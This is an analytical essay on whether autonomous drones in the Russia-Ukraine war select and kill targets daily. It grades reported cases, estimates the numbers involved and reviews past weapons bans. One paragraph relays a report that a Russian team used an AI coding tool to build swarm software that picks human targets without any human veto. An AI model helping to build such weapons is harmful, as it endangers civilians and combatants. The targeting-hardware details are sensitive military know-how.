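Even if the Ukrainian account is correct, the software had a narrow choice, because people had already selected the gas station. Its tanks stay in one place, and a crew might have known about them from a satellite image. The crew could then argue that it had chosen the tanks at this station as a specific group of objects, and that the software only had to find them. Under paragraph 25 of the UN text, and probably under the American directive too, that argument might take the weapon outside the definition.

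However, the software had learned to recognise propane tanks in general. If the crew did not know where the tanks stood, or whether the station had any, the software selected the object. It might also have selected a water tank next door that looked similar from above. Unless evidence emerges that the crew had identified the tanks beforehand, it is more natural to say that people chose the site and left the software to choose the target.

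The same kind of drone could receive much broader orders. According to Gwara Media, Beskrestnov said in September that a crew can show an AI drone what a warehouse looks like, then tell it to fly in a certain direction and attack the first one it detects. The software would then select the building to destroy, and nobody would be watching to stop the drone if it mistook a school gym for a warehouse.

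How these deaths are classified also depends on whether the Molniya had selected a target before it crashed. If it had already picked a tank and struck the building on its way there, the deaths resulted from an attack on a target that software selected, just as people killed by a gunner's missed shot are victims of the gunner's attack. But if it hit the building before it recognised any tank, the software had selected nothing, and Bubynets, Svirin and Karpii died when an autonomous weapon crashed on a route that people had drawn.

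The Insider reports that the drone selected a target in the final stretch, and Dubow writes that it "determined targets on its own". Both describe how the system was meant to work, and it is hard to see how anyone could know exactly when it selected a target without data from the drone. The three deaths probably count under the narrow reading of Knutov's claim, but the lack of such data is one reason not to treat them as proven cases.

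### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

The Ukrainian test was a much clearer case of target selection, if it happened as Oleksandr (Alexander) Kokhanovskyy describes. Kokhanovskyy, a co-owner of the drone company Aero Center, told New Scientist in June 2026 that a Ukrainian unit had sent ten of his quadcopters to hunt by themselves two years earlier. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, the plan was for the drones to fly three to five kilometres to a section of the front in about ten minutes, then switch to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model would search for and attack targets.

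People chose the area and start time of the hunt, but not the individual building, vehicle or soldier to attack. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, according to Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication*. "Everything" presumably meant every target the model could recognise, not every object in the area. The published accounts do not specify which target classes the model had learned, or how it would have responded to a wounded man or a soldier with his hands up.

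AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that the quadcopters sent back no video and had no other link to the ground. The soldiers later flew piloted drones over the area to see the results. According to Kokhanovskyy, the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers and one truck".

He was not at the trial, which according to Glavnoe he said a Ukrainian military unit had carried out near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. He knows his own drones well, but his account is second-hand because he had to rely on the unit for what happened at the front. He dates the trial to 2024. Glavnoe also reports him saying that it took place during counteroffensive operations, which fits slightly better with 2023, when Ukraine was trying to push the Russians back around Bakhmut. That may be loose wording, but a date and the name of the unit would be useful.

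The reported number of dead changed as the story spread. dev.ua wrote of several Russian soldiers, while Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reported two and said the drone maker had "confirmed" the killings, though he had only said that they took place. All these articles trace back to his remarks, so they can't corroborate one another.

Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge University's Central Asia Forum, wrote in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that Ukraine's government has not confirmed the test and probably won't. He adds that such attacks are hard to verify because a weapon that works without a data link may leave no operator log or video. The quadcopters are clearly autonomous because they have no such link, but its absence also removes most of the evidence.

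Piloted drones can find bodies, but their footage may not show what killed them. Soldiers on this part of the front were also dying from artillery, mines and ordinary FPV drones. The case would be much stronger if the unit had filmed the same men alive and the truck intact shortly before the test. Quadcopter wreckage beside each target would also help, but no account of the test mentions such wreckage or earlier footage.

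Kokhanovskyy has commercial reasons to talk about autonomy. He is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that need a human only at the last step, and he believes Ukraine should change its rules against autonomous targeting. If his quadcopters chose their own targets two years ago, he is a pioneer. But he described a single trial with modest results and said his company had never used the technology more widely, which makes it less likely that he invented the story to impress customers.

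If each target took one drone, the ten drones that hit two soldiers and a truck would have succeeded about 30 percent of the time. That is no better than CSIS's figures for highly skilled pilots. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that one academic concluded the test must have shown that armies fight more effectively with humans in the loop. Kokhanovskyy blames existing restrictions for the project's lack of progress, and he may be right. Either way, ten drones are too few to show how well the technology works.

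The 2024 drones may not have been the first in this war to pick their own targets. dev.ua cites reports from 2023 that Ukrainian drones with AI had found and attacked vehicles without human help. These attacks could have killed people, since vehicles usually have drivers, but dev.ua does not connect them with any deaths. The reports are therefore further evidence that the technology existed, but they do not add to the known death toll.

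### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

The other Ukrainian tests have a more official source. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had by then left his post as defence minister but was in a position to know, said that Ukraine's armed forces were testing in Russian-occupied Crimea AI systems that select targets independently. His statement suggests that Russia was not the only side pursuing autonomous target selection.

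Meduza wrote in August that there had been no reports of deaths from these attacks. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reported Killed Ukrainian Civilians* made a narrower claim, that the tests had caused no civilian casualties, which would still be true if a test had killed a Russian soldier. Deaths could also have gone unreported, because the Ukrainian army may not know the result of every attack deep in occupied territory, especially if the drone sends nothing back, and Russian authorities have reasons to withhold information about losses there.

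It is also unclear what the drones could select. A drone that patrols a road for trucks has much more choice than one that chooses between two radar stations at a known base. Beskrestnov said in September that Ukraine had prototypes of AI-driven drones, but that its neural-network specialists concentrated on searching reconnaissance images for the enemy's hiding places. This agrees with Fedorov's description of tests and suggests that the drones in Crimea were still experimental in the summer of 2026.

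### The Hornets over the supply routes

In contrast, Ukraine used Hornets, which some Russians call "Marsianin-2", on a large scale that summer. In June they reportedly struck many targets around Mariupol, on the routes between Russia and Crimea, according to Cory Alpert in The Straits Times, who called the drones "fully artificial intelligence-powered". In July, Axe described autonomous drones "pummeling Russian supply lines", with a picture of a Hornet about to hit a van.

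Someone may well have died in that van, but the picture cannot show whether a person chose it as the target. An operator could have marked the van from many kilometres away, or a crew could have sent the Hornet along a road, set to attack vehicles. Alpert wrote that the drones were "programmed to lock on to targets", which would also describe a drone that follows a target its pilot has picked. Axe discussed these drones as part of the spread of terminal guidance, in which a human normally selects the vehicle.

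Alpert's article is an opinion piece about arms control. It names no victims and cites no recovered software or statements from a Hornet crew. The Russian designer Dmitry Kuzyakin did not explain whether the drone's recognition algorithms choose the target or help an operator find it. The manufacturer, Swift Beat, and the Ukrainian units would know. The Hornet has probably killed many more people than the Zaporizhzhia Molniya, but the evidence so far that the Hornet chose its own targets is considerably weaker.

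### Russia's V2U

CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia "has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", referring to the V2U attack drone. Ukrainians who took apart intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run recognition and decision-making software, but none of the communication parts an operator would need. In combat, the drones reportedly kept flying through jamming, selected their own targets and coordinated in groups using visual markings, which would let them follow one another without radio.

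The V2U may be the unnamed drone in ISW's June 2025 survey, which also flew in groups and selected its own targets. Drones can fly in formation to a target that people chose, so the apparent swarm behaviour does not establish independent target selection. CSIS's claim that the V2U selects its own targets relies partly on observed behaviour. Someone who sees a drone circle a street and dive at a truck can reasonably suspect that it found the truck by itself. The suspicion is stronger if nobody transmitted commands, particularly if the truck was moving, because a crew cannot enter a moving vehicle's future position before launch.

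CSIS based its study on open sources, including more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and checked them against interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and foreign military experts. Its evidence is broader than that for the 2024 Ukrainian test. CSIS still qualifies its finding with "likely", and judges that Russia has achieved "functional independence at the tactical edge", not comprehensive autonomy. The V2U may be able to finish an attack without help, but people still decide where to send it and why.

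It is less certain that the V2U has killed anyone. CSIS says that Russia kept deploying the drone "despite resulting civilian casualties", a term that can include the wounded. Bondar, also at CSIS, later called the deaths in Zaporizhzhia the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian autonomous system. Both statements can be true if the V2U had injured civilians without killing any, or if nobody had documented the deaths well enough. Either way, the V2U adds less to a count of the dead than CSIS's confident summary might suggest.

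Beskrestnov says Russian forces used V2Us against gas stations in Kharkiv in May 2026, the month Knutov spoke to Dagens PS. The V2U is therefore the best candidate for an autonomous weapon that was attacking real targets when Knutov made his claim. But the V2U is Russian, and accounts of his remarks mention Ukraine's "Marsianin-2". Gwara Media gives no number of victims for the Kharkiv attacks.

In Kharkiv, as in Zaporizhzhia, Russia reportedly attacked gas stations with AI drones that needed no pilot. A gas station is a sensible target for testing a limited recognition program because it has a distinctive roof and forecourt and simply shaped tanks. The repeated choice of gas stations therefore makes the Ukrainian explanation of the July strike on Zaporizhzhia slightly more plausible. It doesn't rule out preset coordinates, because gas stations are also fixed and easy to find on a map.

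### Long-range weapons and new swarm software

Russia's longer-range drones and cruise missiles could eventually do far more damage than a Molniya. In a November 2026 study, Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN report that Russia already uses weapons that navigate without satellites, lock on to targets automatically and keep steering after losing their operators. They cite Ukrainian intelligence for the further claim that some drones and cruise missiles can now search for objects and choose which to attack.

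Equipment for the first level has become cheaper and smaller. The older Kh-101 cruise missile compares terrain images using a unit that weighs about 20 kilograms and has a 1980s-type Intel processor. The much smaller Susanin module now does this in the Geran-4 and Geran-5 drones. These weapons can reach a place without satellite signals, but people could have made every choice in an attack on a fixed place. The same doubt applies to the strike on Kyiv on 2 December.

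On 12 August, Ukrainian military intelligence also reported hardware for the second level, a Jetson Orin in a new cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom, according to The Insider. Markings dated the module to March 2025. The computer could help the missile recognise a target, refine its aim at a preset one or simply navigate. The module is not evidence of a particular death, and it is weaker evidence of target selection than the readable code in Zaporizhzhia.

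The Molfar study explains why Russia would want missiles and long-range drones that find their own targets. Without satellite links or a chain of relays, a crew cannot steer a distant weapon at a moving target, so the weapon can attack only known coordinates. Software that recognises trucks or launchers would remove that limit. The study argues that existing hardware and software can already do this, and that even a 25 percent error rate would not matter much if the weapons were cheap and numerous. Such errors could still harm people near a misidentified object.

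Russian engineers have worked towards such weapons for years. The study mentions Dmitry Gavrilov, of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, who spoke in 2022 about processing drone images in real time and later co-authored patents for recognising military vehicles. Patents are good evidence of intent, but they can describe methods that no weapon uses. Dubow argues that Russia has done well in this area, despite lagging behind in advanced AI models, because it invested in narrow uses, of which recognising tanks is one.

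In September 2026, DroneXL relayed a statement by the American AI company Anthropic that a freelance Russian team had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to write software for swarms of attack drones. According to Anthropic, the software picks targets, including people, and no human can veto its choices. That would be a far wider range of targets than propane tanks at a gas station. DroneXL doesn't mention a strike, so the case is evidence of an attempt to build such a weapon, but not yet of any deaths.

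### The earlier dispute over Libya

Accounts of such cases can become exaggerated when retold, as happened with the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, in Libya. A UN panel described how the weapon was programmed but did not identify anyone it had killed after choosing the target itself. In The Straits Times, Alpert presented the panel's account as a finding that the Kargu-2 had attacked retreating combatants without any human making a decision.

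The Kargu-2 may have killed people after choosing them as targets itself. A retreating force under attack from drones will have casualties, and few people could have inspected the wreckage or questioned the crews. But the same fighters also faced piloted aircraft, and the Kargu-2 has modes in which an operator picks the target. Sari's objection to the panel's account therefore still stands.

It seems better to grade these cases by the strength of their evidence than to apply a single test to all of them. Accepting the Libyan case because of what the weapon could do means accepting the Hornet and V2U cases as well, and requiring a flight log would exclude Zaporizhzhia too.

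### Grading the cases

The table below calls the choice of target "narrow" if software picked an object at a site that people had chosen, and "wide" if it could attack whatever it recognised in an area. Evidence is "strong" if investigators have a log, video or crew testimony from the fatal attack, "moderate" if they have physical evidence from closely related weapons, and "weak" if the case depends on someone's claim or on what the weapon can do. No case has strong evidence.

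| Case | Reported level of target selection | Deaths attributed to it | Evidence that software chose the target | Evidence linking that choice to a death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | Narrow: a propane tank at a chosen gas station | Three named civilians | Moderate: code, computers and missing antennas in similar drones | Moderate: the deaths are certain, but the drone crashed before reaching a tank |
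| Ukrainian quadcopters near Bakhmut, 2024 | Wide: anything recognised in a section of the front | "A couple" of soldiers | Weak: the maker's description | Weak: second-hand account of a later check by piloted drones |
| Ukrainian tests in Crimea, 2026 | Unclear | None reported by August 2026 | Weak: a former minister's statement, though a well-placed one | None |
| Hornet, summer 2026 | Unclear; a pilot may choose the target | None identified | Weak: descriptions in the press | None |
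| V2U, by May 2026 | Probably wide, within an area people chose | Civilian casualties, no number of dead | Moderate: missing communication parts, onboard computer and behaviour | Weak: no identified death |
| Russian long-range drones and missiles, 2026 | Unclear | None identified | Weak: intelligence claims and a suitable computer in one missile | None |
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Possibly wide | None identified | Weak: the UN panel's account of its programming | Weak and disputed |

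## Whether the killing is daily

Neither army has published a count of the people its autonomous weapons have killed, so nobody can directly check whether they kill every day. But we can estimate that about three such deaths a day would be enough for the claim to be true. In a war this large, that is probably less than one percent of all military deaths.

### How many drones the armies use

Russia used 8,836 kamikaze drones, which explode on their targets, in 24 hours at the start of December 2026, and more than 10,000 on one day in October (Katola, 2026). Most of these must have been first-person-view (FPV) drones and other short-range types, because the Ukrainian air force counted only 185 long-range drones even in a large strike on the night of 31 July (ISW, 2026).

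Daily totals of Russian kamikaze drones vary widely. Around the end of 2025, Ukraine's General Staff counted 7,601 on one day (Interfax-Ukraine's *General Staff reports 126 combat clashes during day*) and 3,523 on another (Interfax-Ukraine's *General Staff records 278 combat clashes in past 24 hours*).

Figures for Ukraine's own drones are rougher. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) put Ukraine's use at 30 percent above Russia's in April, without explaining the basis for the figure. If that still held in December, Ukraine would have used about 11,500 drones a day and the two armies together about 20,000. Ukrainian industry could supply that many. It can make more than 8 million FPV drones a year, or about 22,000 a day, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026), though factories may not run at capacity.

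### How many of them have AI

The New York Times reported in an article on AI drones at the end of 2025 that human-piloted drones far outnumber semi-autonomous ones. The reporter had spent 18 months visiting manufacturers, test ranges and front-line units, so the judgement is well informed, but the article gives no ratio. The comparison also covers only piloted and semi-autonomous drones, so it doesn't show how many drones choose their own targets.

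According to the article, NORDA Dynamics had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules to front-line units by the end of 2025. That is about 0.6 percent of Ukraine's annual FPV production capacity, but other companies sell similar modules, so the combined share was higher. The article also cites a manufacturer's pamphlet, according to which Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025, and pilots who spoke of thousands more since.

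The share has almost certainly grown. Trench Art described AI terminal guidance as widely adopted by July 2026, and cost is no longer much of an obstacle. A Ukrainian FPV drone with The Fourth Law's guidance module costs $448, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine Just Put AI Into Its FPV Drones*. DroneXL's *Ukraine's AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reported that the module adds 10 to 20 percent to a drone's price. Fuchs's *KI am Schlachtfeld* (November 2026) said that both sides' drones increasingly fly with the help of AI, also without giving a percentage.

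Fibre-optic drones have little need for AI guidance, so their widespread use makes it less likely that such guidance is already the norm. StrategyPage estimates that they make up 32 percent of Ukraine's drones and 24 percent of Russia's. If that is right and none of them has AI guidance, half of each side's drones could have it only if about three-quarters of Ukraine's other drones and two-thirds of Russia's did.

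Drones that select targets are a much smaller group. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) concluded in March that military AI was "still mainly human-in-the-loop". The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* calls full autonomy rare. It describes one weapon that needs no human approval for each attack, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor, which attacks other drones rather than people.

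The closest available figure for autonomous attack drones comes from ISW's June 2025 survey, which cites a report of 30 to 50 Russian launches a day in test configurations. Forty a day would be about 0.5 or 1.1 percent of Russia's daily total the following winter, depending on which of the two totals is used. Nobody seems to have published a later figure.

Danylo Tsvok of the defence ministry's AI centre told AP in April 2026 that smart weapons could be working together under a shared system "within three to five years", or between 2029 and 2031. That is much more ambitious than having the first drones select targets, and a few dozen autonomous drones a day could fly without any such network.

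Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law made a similar distinction in October 2025, saying that one-off demonstrations of full autonomy were already feasible but that "massive deployment" was "nowhere in sight", according to DroneXL. Daily killing requires more than a demonstration but, in a war with 20,000 drone flights a day, less than mass deployment.

### How many casualties drones cause

Ukrainian estimates of drones' share of Russian casualties have risen. In January 2026 the National Security and Defense Council attributed 60 percent of Russian losses to FPV drones. Euromaidan Press later put the FPV share at up to 90 percent. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in September that drones accounted for 95 percent of battlefield strikes. Many strikes hit vehicles or equipment, so Fedorov's figure does not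 measure the share of deaths caused by drones.

According to ISW, Serhii Beskrestnov, citing a medical facility near Pokrovsk, said in 2025 that FPV attacks along highways had caused 70 percent of the injuries to Ukrainian soldiers and civilians there. The share may have been lower elsewhere, because Russian drones were attacking the supply roads in that area heavily at the time.

The most detailed monthly figures come from Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the armed forces. *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (Militarnyi, 2026) reports their claim to have hit 13,468 Russian soldiers in September 2026, 16,796 in October and 20,002 in November. The November figure is about 29 percent of the Russian casualties Ukraine reported for that month. It excludes soldiers hit by other units' drones, which must be responsible for many of the remaining casualties.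 *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Hit Up to 100,000 Russian Troops in Late 2025* (Kabachynskyi, 2026) relays President Zelenskyy's statement that drones from all Ukrainian units struck 35,000 Russian soldiers in December 2025.

All these counts include the wounded. Ukraine's daily bulletins on Russian losses also do not give the number killed, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026), so any figure for daily deaths must assume what share of casualties died.

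### How few deaths would be enough

The General Staff reported 42,860 Russian casualties in July 2026, or about 1,383 a day. If a third of them died, about 461 Russians were killed each day, and one autonomous killing a day would be 0.2 percent of those deaths.

If autonomous weapons killed an average of one person a day, about 37 percent of days would still pass without such a killing, assuming that the killings are independent of one another and the average rate is constant. Under those assumptions, the number of killings per day follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of a day with none is e^(−λ), where λ is the average number per day.

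For a killing to occur on at least 95 percent of days, 1 − e^(−λ) must be at least 0.95, so λ must be at least about 3 deaths a day, or 0.65 percent of 461. If "every day" is taken literally, a 95 percent chance of a killing on every day of July requires about 6.4 deaths a day, or 1.4 percent.

The assumption that a third of casualties died makes a considerable difference. It is close to CSIS's estimate of up to 450,000 Russian deaths among about 1.4 million casualties by June 2026, reported in NV's *Ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses at nearly 8-to-1, CSIS says* (2026). Ukraine's leaders have given very different figures. Commander-in-chief Oleksandr Syrskyi estimated that about 110,000 of 416,550 Russian casualties in 2025 had died, according to Euromaidan Press, which noted that this did not match his ratio for 2024. In July 2026 Zelenskyy said that almost 700,000 of about 1.6 million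 casualties since 2022 had been killed. In March he had said that nearly two Russians were dying for each one wounded, according to Gwara Media's *Ratio of Russian to Ukrainian military casualties is now 8:1* (2026).

The table applies each share to July and to November, when the General Staff reported a record 68,104 casualties, according to ForUA's *Листопад став рекордним за втратами армії РФ* (2026). Each percentage is the proportion of Russian deaths that autonomous weapons would have to cause to reach three deaths a day.

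| Share of casualties who died | Deaths a day in July | Autonomous share needed | Deaths a day in November | Autonomous share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% (Syrskyi, for 2025) | 365 | 0.82% | 599 | 0.50% |
| 33% (assumption) | 461 | 0.65% | 757 | 0.40% |
| 44% (Zelenskyy, since 2022) | 605 | 0.50% | 993 | 0.30% |
| 67% (Zelenskyy, for early 2026) | 922 | 0.33% | 1,513 | 0.20% |

The General Staff may also overstate its enemy's losses. Meduza's *Russia's military losses in Ukraine surpass any major power since WWII* (2026) warns that wounded soldiers who return to the front make the true toll hard to determine. If the real number of casualties were half the official one, every percentage in the table would double, but the highest would still be only 1.6 percent.

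The assumption of independence is weaker, because deaths come in clusters. If each fatal attack killed two people, three fatal attacks a day would mean six deaths, or 1.3 percent of July's total. Weather also affects many drones at once. The Unmanned Systems Forces hit 437 soldiers on 13 November, when Russian troops attacked under fog, down from 688 the day before, according to *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026). If autonomous killings fell in the same proportion, from an average of 3 to 1.9, the chance of at least one that day would fall from 95 to 85 percent.

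All of these percentages are shares of Russian deaths, so they apply to Ukrainian weapons. The evidence of autonomous attacks is better for two Russian drones, the Molniya and the V2U, and far fewer Ukrainians than Russians are dying. CSIS's *Russia-Ukraine War in 10 Charts* estimates 100,000 to 140,000 Ukrainian military deaths between February 2022 and December 2025, or about 70 to 100 a day. Three deaths a day would be 3 to 4 percent of that total. Meduza criticises the basis of this estimate and points to the UALosses project, which had listed 87,000 Ukrainians as killed and 85,900 as missing. If all the missing were dead, the share would be about 2.4 percent. If Ukraine had one casualty for every eight Russian ones, as CSIS estimated for early 2026, and a third of those casualties died, the share would be about 5 percent.

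So for Russian weapons alone to reach the same daily number, a much larger share of their killings would have to be autonomous. The share needed would be somewhat lower than these figures imply, because they leave out the civilians Russian drones kill.

Hundreds of people die each day in this war, so autonomous weapons could be killing daily even if pilots chose the target in 99 percent of killings. The abundance of piloted drones therefore does not refute Knutov. But the same arithmetic doesn't show that any autonomous killings happened. It gives the number of deaths that anyone making the claim needs evidence for.

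### The test under three definitions

On the broad reading, which includes deaths from mines, autonomous weapons very probably do kill daily, though because of mines rather than AI. If drones caused 90 percent of the 461 Russian deaths a day in July, about 46 a day had other causes. If mines caused just one in fifteen of those, they killed about three Russians a day, before counting Ukrainian soldiers and civilians.

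A middle reading counts every death in which AI steered the weapon during its final approach, even if a pilot had chosen the target. If drones caused 80 percent of the deaths in July, they killed about 369 Russians a day, and AI guidance would need to have played a part in 0.8 percent of those deaths, or about three a day. The Underdog alone might account for that many. If units used 50,000 modules evenly over a year, they would launch about 137 a day, and one in 45 would need to kill someone. There is no direct count of these deaths either, but it is hard to find plausible numbers under which the claim fails. By mid-2026, with terminal guidance in wide use, people were almost certainly dying this way every day.

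Under the narrow reading, in which the weapon itself must have selected the target, there are far too few known cases to establish daily killing. They are three civilians killed in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 and, according to a drone maker, a couple of soldiers killed near Bakhmut two years earlier. Three deaths a day from mid-May, around the time of Knutov's statement, to early December 2026 would total about 600. Only the three in Zaporizhzhia are publicly known from that period, so for Knutov to be right, the other 99.5 percent must have gone unreported.

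The Russian drones in ISW's 2025 survey show how daily killing could have gone unnoticed. CSIS' interviewees said that small FPV drones succeed in 10 to 15 percent of missions. If 30 to 50 autonomous drones a day had the same success rate, they would have hit between three and eight targets a day. If most of those hits had killed someone, this one type could have caused close to three deaths a day a year before Knutov spoke.

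Each step of that calculation is uncertain. The number of launches comes from a single expert, and "test configurations" may include flights on which the software did not choose a target. Many targets would have been empty vehicles or buildings. CSIS mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U but did not describe a steady series of deaths.

The Molniya also flies often enough for daily autonomous killing to be possible. On 1 August 2026, a Ukrainian brigade near Zaporizhzhia reported no more than 30 Molniyas in 18 hours in its area, down from 60 earlier, according to ISW. If one in ten had carried the target-recognition software, that would have been three or four autonomous flights a day over one brigade. Most Molniyas have a pilot, but nobody has published how many do not, so the real proportion could be much higher or close to zero.

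Daily autonomous killing in the narrow sense was therefore possible in 2026, and Kryzhanivska's December report on Russian designs makes it more plausible at the end of the year than in May. But her report describes what the weapons can do, and the evidence doesn't show that such killing was happening every day.

### Why nobody has a count

An attack drone normally destroys itself and the computer that would show how it chose its target. Investigators mostly learn from drones that failed to explode or were shot down, and these may differ from the ones that worked. Collecting fragments at the front is also dangerous. With thousands of drones exploding every day, a soldier's death from an autonomous one would be hard to tell from other drone deaths. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia attracted attention partly because the victims were civilians in a city.

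Ukraine's best system for counting drone hits is poorly suited to finding autonomous ones. The Unmanned Systems Forces verify their hits in Delta, and crews normally have video from the drone itself. A drone without a radio link sends nothing back, so another drone has to film the result.

Secrecy delays the release of any evidence. Toggweiler notes in *Ukraine* that the Ukrainian test near Bakhmut became public only about two years later. If that delay is typical, reports of killings in May 2026 would appear in 2028. Any count published today is therefore likely to be too low, by an unknown amount.

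Autonomous killings are even harder to count when a weapon's software can switch between manual and automatic target selection, because the wreckage and wounds look the same either way.

Even so, the Ukrainian government may have better data than it has published. Soldiers who use certain AI-equipped drones earn extra points towards new equipment, according to United24 Media, so officials presumably need to know which strikes used these drones. They could publish that number each month. If they also counted strikes in which software chose the target, it would be much clearer whether autonomous weapons are killing daily, at least for Ukraine's army.

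A random sample of deaths would also help. If autonomous weapons caused 0.65 percent of deaths, investigators would have to establish whether a person or the weapon chose the target in about 460 sampled deaths to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one autonomous case. Journalists have closely examined only a handful of attacks, which is far too few, and they did not pick them at random.

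### Who benefits from which answer

Without a count, the public has to rely on claims from people who often have something to gain. Russian sources are not all biased in the same direction, because commentators benefit from portraying Ukraine's weapons as out of control, while weapons designers such as Dmitry Kuzyakin benefit from belittling them.

Ukrainian officials want allies to fund military AI and don't want to frighten them, so they have a reason to play down autonomy in their own weapons and emphasise it in Russia's. Britain's defence ministry helps to fund Tsvok's centre, and he told AP that the aim was not to build fully autonomous "killer robots". Fedorov quoted his figure of 95 percent while calling for a new "Army of Robots", so he was also arguing for more machines.

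Drone makers have a commercial reason to advertise AI. KSE Institute reports that Ukrainian defence companies attracted about $129 million in 2025, with the largest investments in AI and software. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presented the Bakhmut deaths only as an arms producer's claim. Azhnyuk has a different interest, because his module leaves the choice of target to a pilot, and his business isn't harmed if customers think full autonomy is a long way off.

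Campaigners for a ban benefit when people believe the danger is close, so they have reason to accept Knutov's claim of daily killing but not his claim that controls come too late. Journalists also gain from a dramatic story. Niemeyer (2026) is headlined *Die Drohne entscheidet selbst, wen sie tötet* ("The drone itself decides whom it kills"), although the software in the Zaporizhzhia drone was apparently looking for propane tanks.

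Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, who made the drones in the Bakhmut test, reported only one trial, although he would gain a great deal from a record of daily autonomous kills. His account deserves more weight because it goes against his interest. It is modest evidence against routine use on the Ukrainian side in the two years after the test, though he can speak only for his own drones.

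## Whether it is too late for strict controls

Even if autonomous weapons do not yet kill every day, Knutov could be right that strict controls would come too late. Retellings of his remarks give only that conclusion, but his reasoning is probably the common argument that armies already use autonomous weapons and strict controls would require them to give those weapons up. An army at war, the argument goes, will not give up a weapon that it needs and already has.

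The first premise is true if any use counts. Since 1980, warships have carried guns that choose their own targets, and software probably chose the target of the Zaporizhzhia strike in July 2026. But the second premise concerns weapons that armies depend on. The Russian and Ukrainian armies depend on piloted FPV drones, which have trained crews and whole factories behind them. Drones that may choose their own targets have mostly appeared in tests or in small numbers, so an army would lose much less by giving them up.

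Supporters of a treaty agree that delay makes control harder, but they think there is still time to act. The ICRC warns that once armies deploy autonomous weapons widely, the risks will be "far harder to contain". In a joint appeal with the UN in August 2026, it urged governments to act while there was "still a chance to set limits".

### Three weapons that governments restricted

In 1899 Germany, France, Russia and other states promised not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. The promise broke down in the First World War. German troops released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres in 1915, both sides later fired gas shells, and by common estimates gas killed about 90,000 soldiers. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 then outlawed the use of chemical weapons but not their production or storage, and many governments reserved the right to use them in retaliation.

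The armies of the Second World War kept large stocks of chemical weapons but hardly used them on European battlefields, partly because they feared retaliation. But Italy had used gas in Ethiopia, and Japan used it in China, against opponents who could not retaliate with gas. Countries did not agree to ban possession, with inspectors to check it, until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. By 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 72,000 tonnes. Even so, the United States accused Russia in 2024 of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops, which Russia denied.

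Anti-personnel mines are a closer comparison, because they are cheap and useful to soldiers. Armies had laid millions of them over decades before governments agreed to ban them in the 1997 Ottawa Convention. More than 160 states joined, although Russia, the United States and China never did. Members destroyed more than 50 million stored mines, and recorded casualties worldwide fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013. Casualties have risen since, largely because of new wars.

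Five members that border Russia have now left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. The withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. Ukraine, also a member, told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty does not provide for suspension. A member at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

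These departures are good evidence for Knutov's second premise. Governments that fear a neighbour outside a ban may take back a useful weapon, as Ukraine did during this war. But the five that withdrew had stayed in the treaty for at least twelve years, and about 160 states remain. They gave up mines in peacetime, just as governments outlawed the use of gas seven years after the First World War. The premise therefore applies best to armies that are still fighting, and is a poor guide to what governments will accept once a war is over.

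Blinding lasers are the only one of the three cases in which an early ban succeeded. Governments prohibited them in October 1995, before any army had used them widely, in a protocol to the convention under which countries now discuss autonomous weapons. A Chinese company was already offering one for sale, and the US Army had been developing its own. Russia and Ukraine both joined the protocol, and nobody has reported large-scale use since. However, armies gave up little, because they kept their lasers for measuring distance and guiding bombs and had many other ways to disable soldiers. Drones that keep working under jamming are far more useful to both armies in Ukraine.

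Whether a weapons ban holds seems to depend less on timing than on how badly armies need the weapon and whether each side can tell if the other is cheating. The promise of 1899 came early and failed, while the later ban on chemical weapons has mostly held.

### A ban that inspectors could not check

Autonomous weapons differ most from the earlier cases in how hard it is to detect cheating. Making chemical weapons requires a factory and leaves residues that inspectors can sample, and a stock of mines fills a warehouse. A drone that follows a truck marked by its pilot already has the camera, computer and steering needed to select and attack a truck without the pilot. A developer would have to add software that recognises trucks, if it is not there already, and remove the step in which the pilot approves the target. Inspectors could examine the drone and find nothing wrong, and its crew could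 load different software the next day. Destroying stocks would not help much, because anyone with a copy of the software could install it on new drones.

The negotiators of 1995 faced a milder version of this problem, since a powerful laser rangefinder can also blind people. They banned only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The UN experts on autonomous weapons considered a similar purpose-based test but did not adopt it, according to a UN transcript. In den Bosch's capability test stops a manufacturer from escaping the rules by describing a weapon as something else, but it is hard to apply to a drone whose abilities change with a software update.

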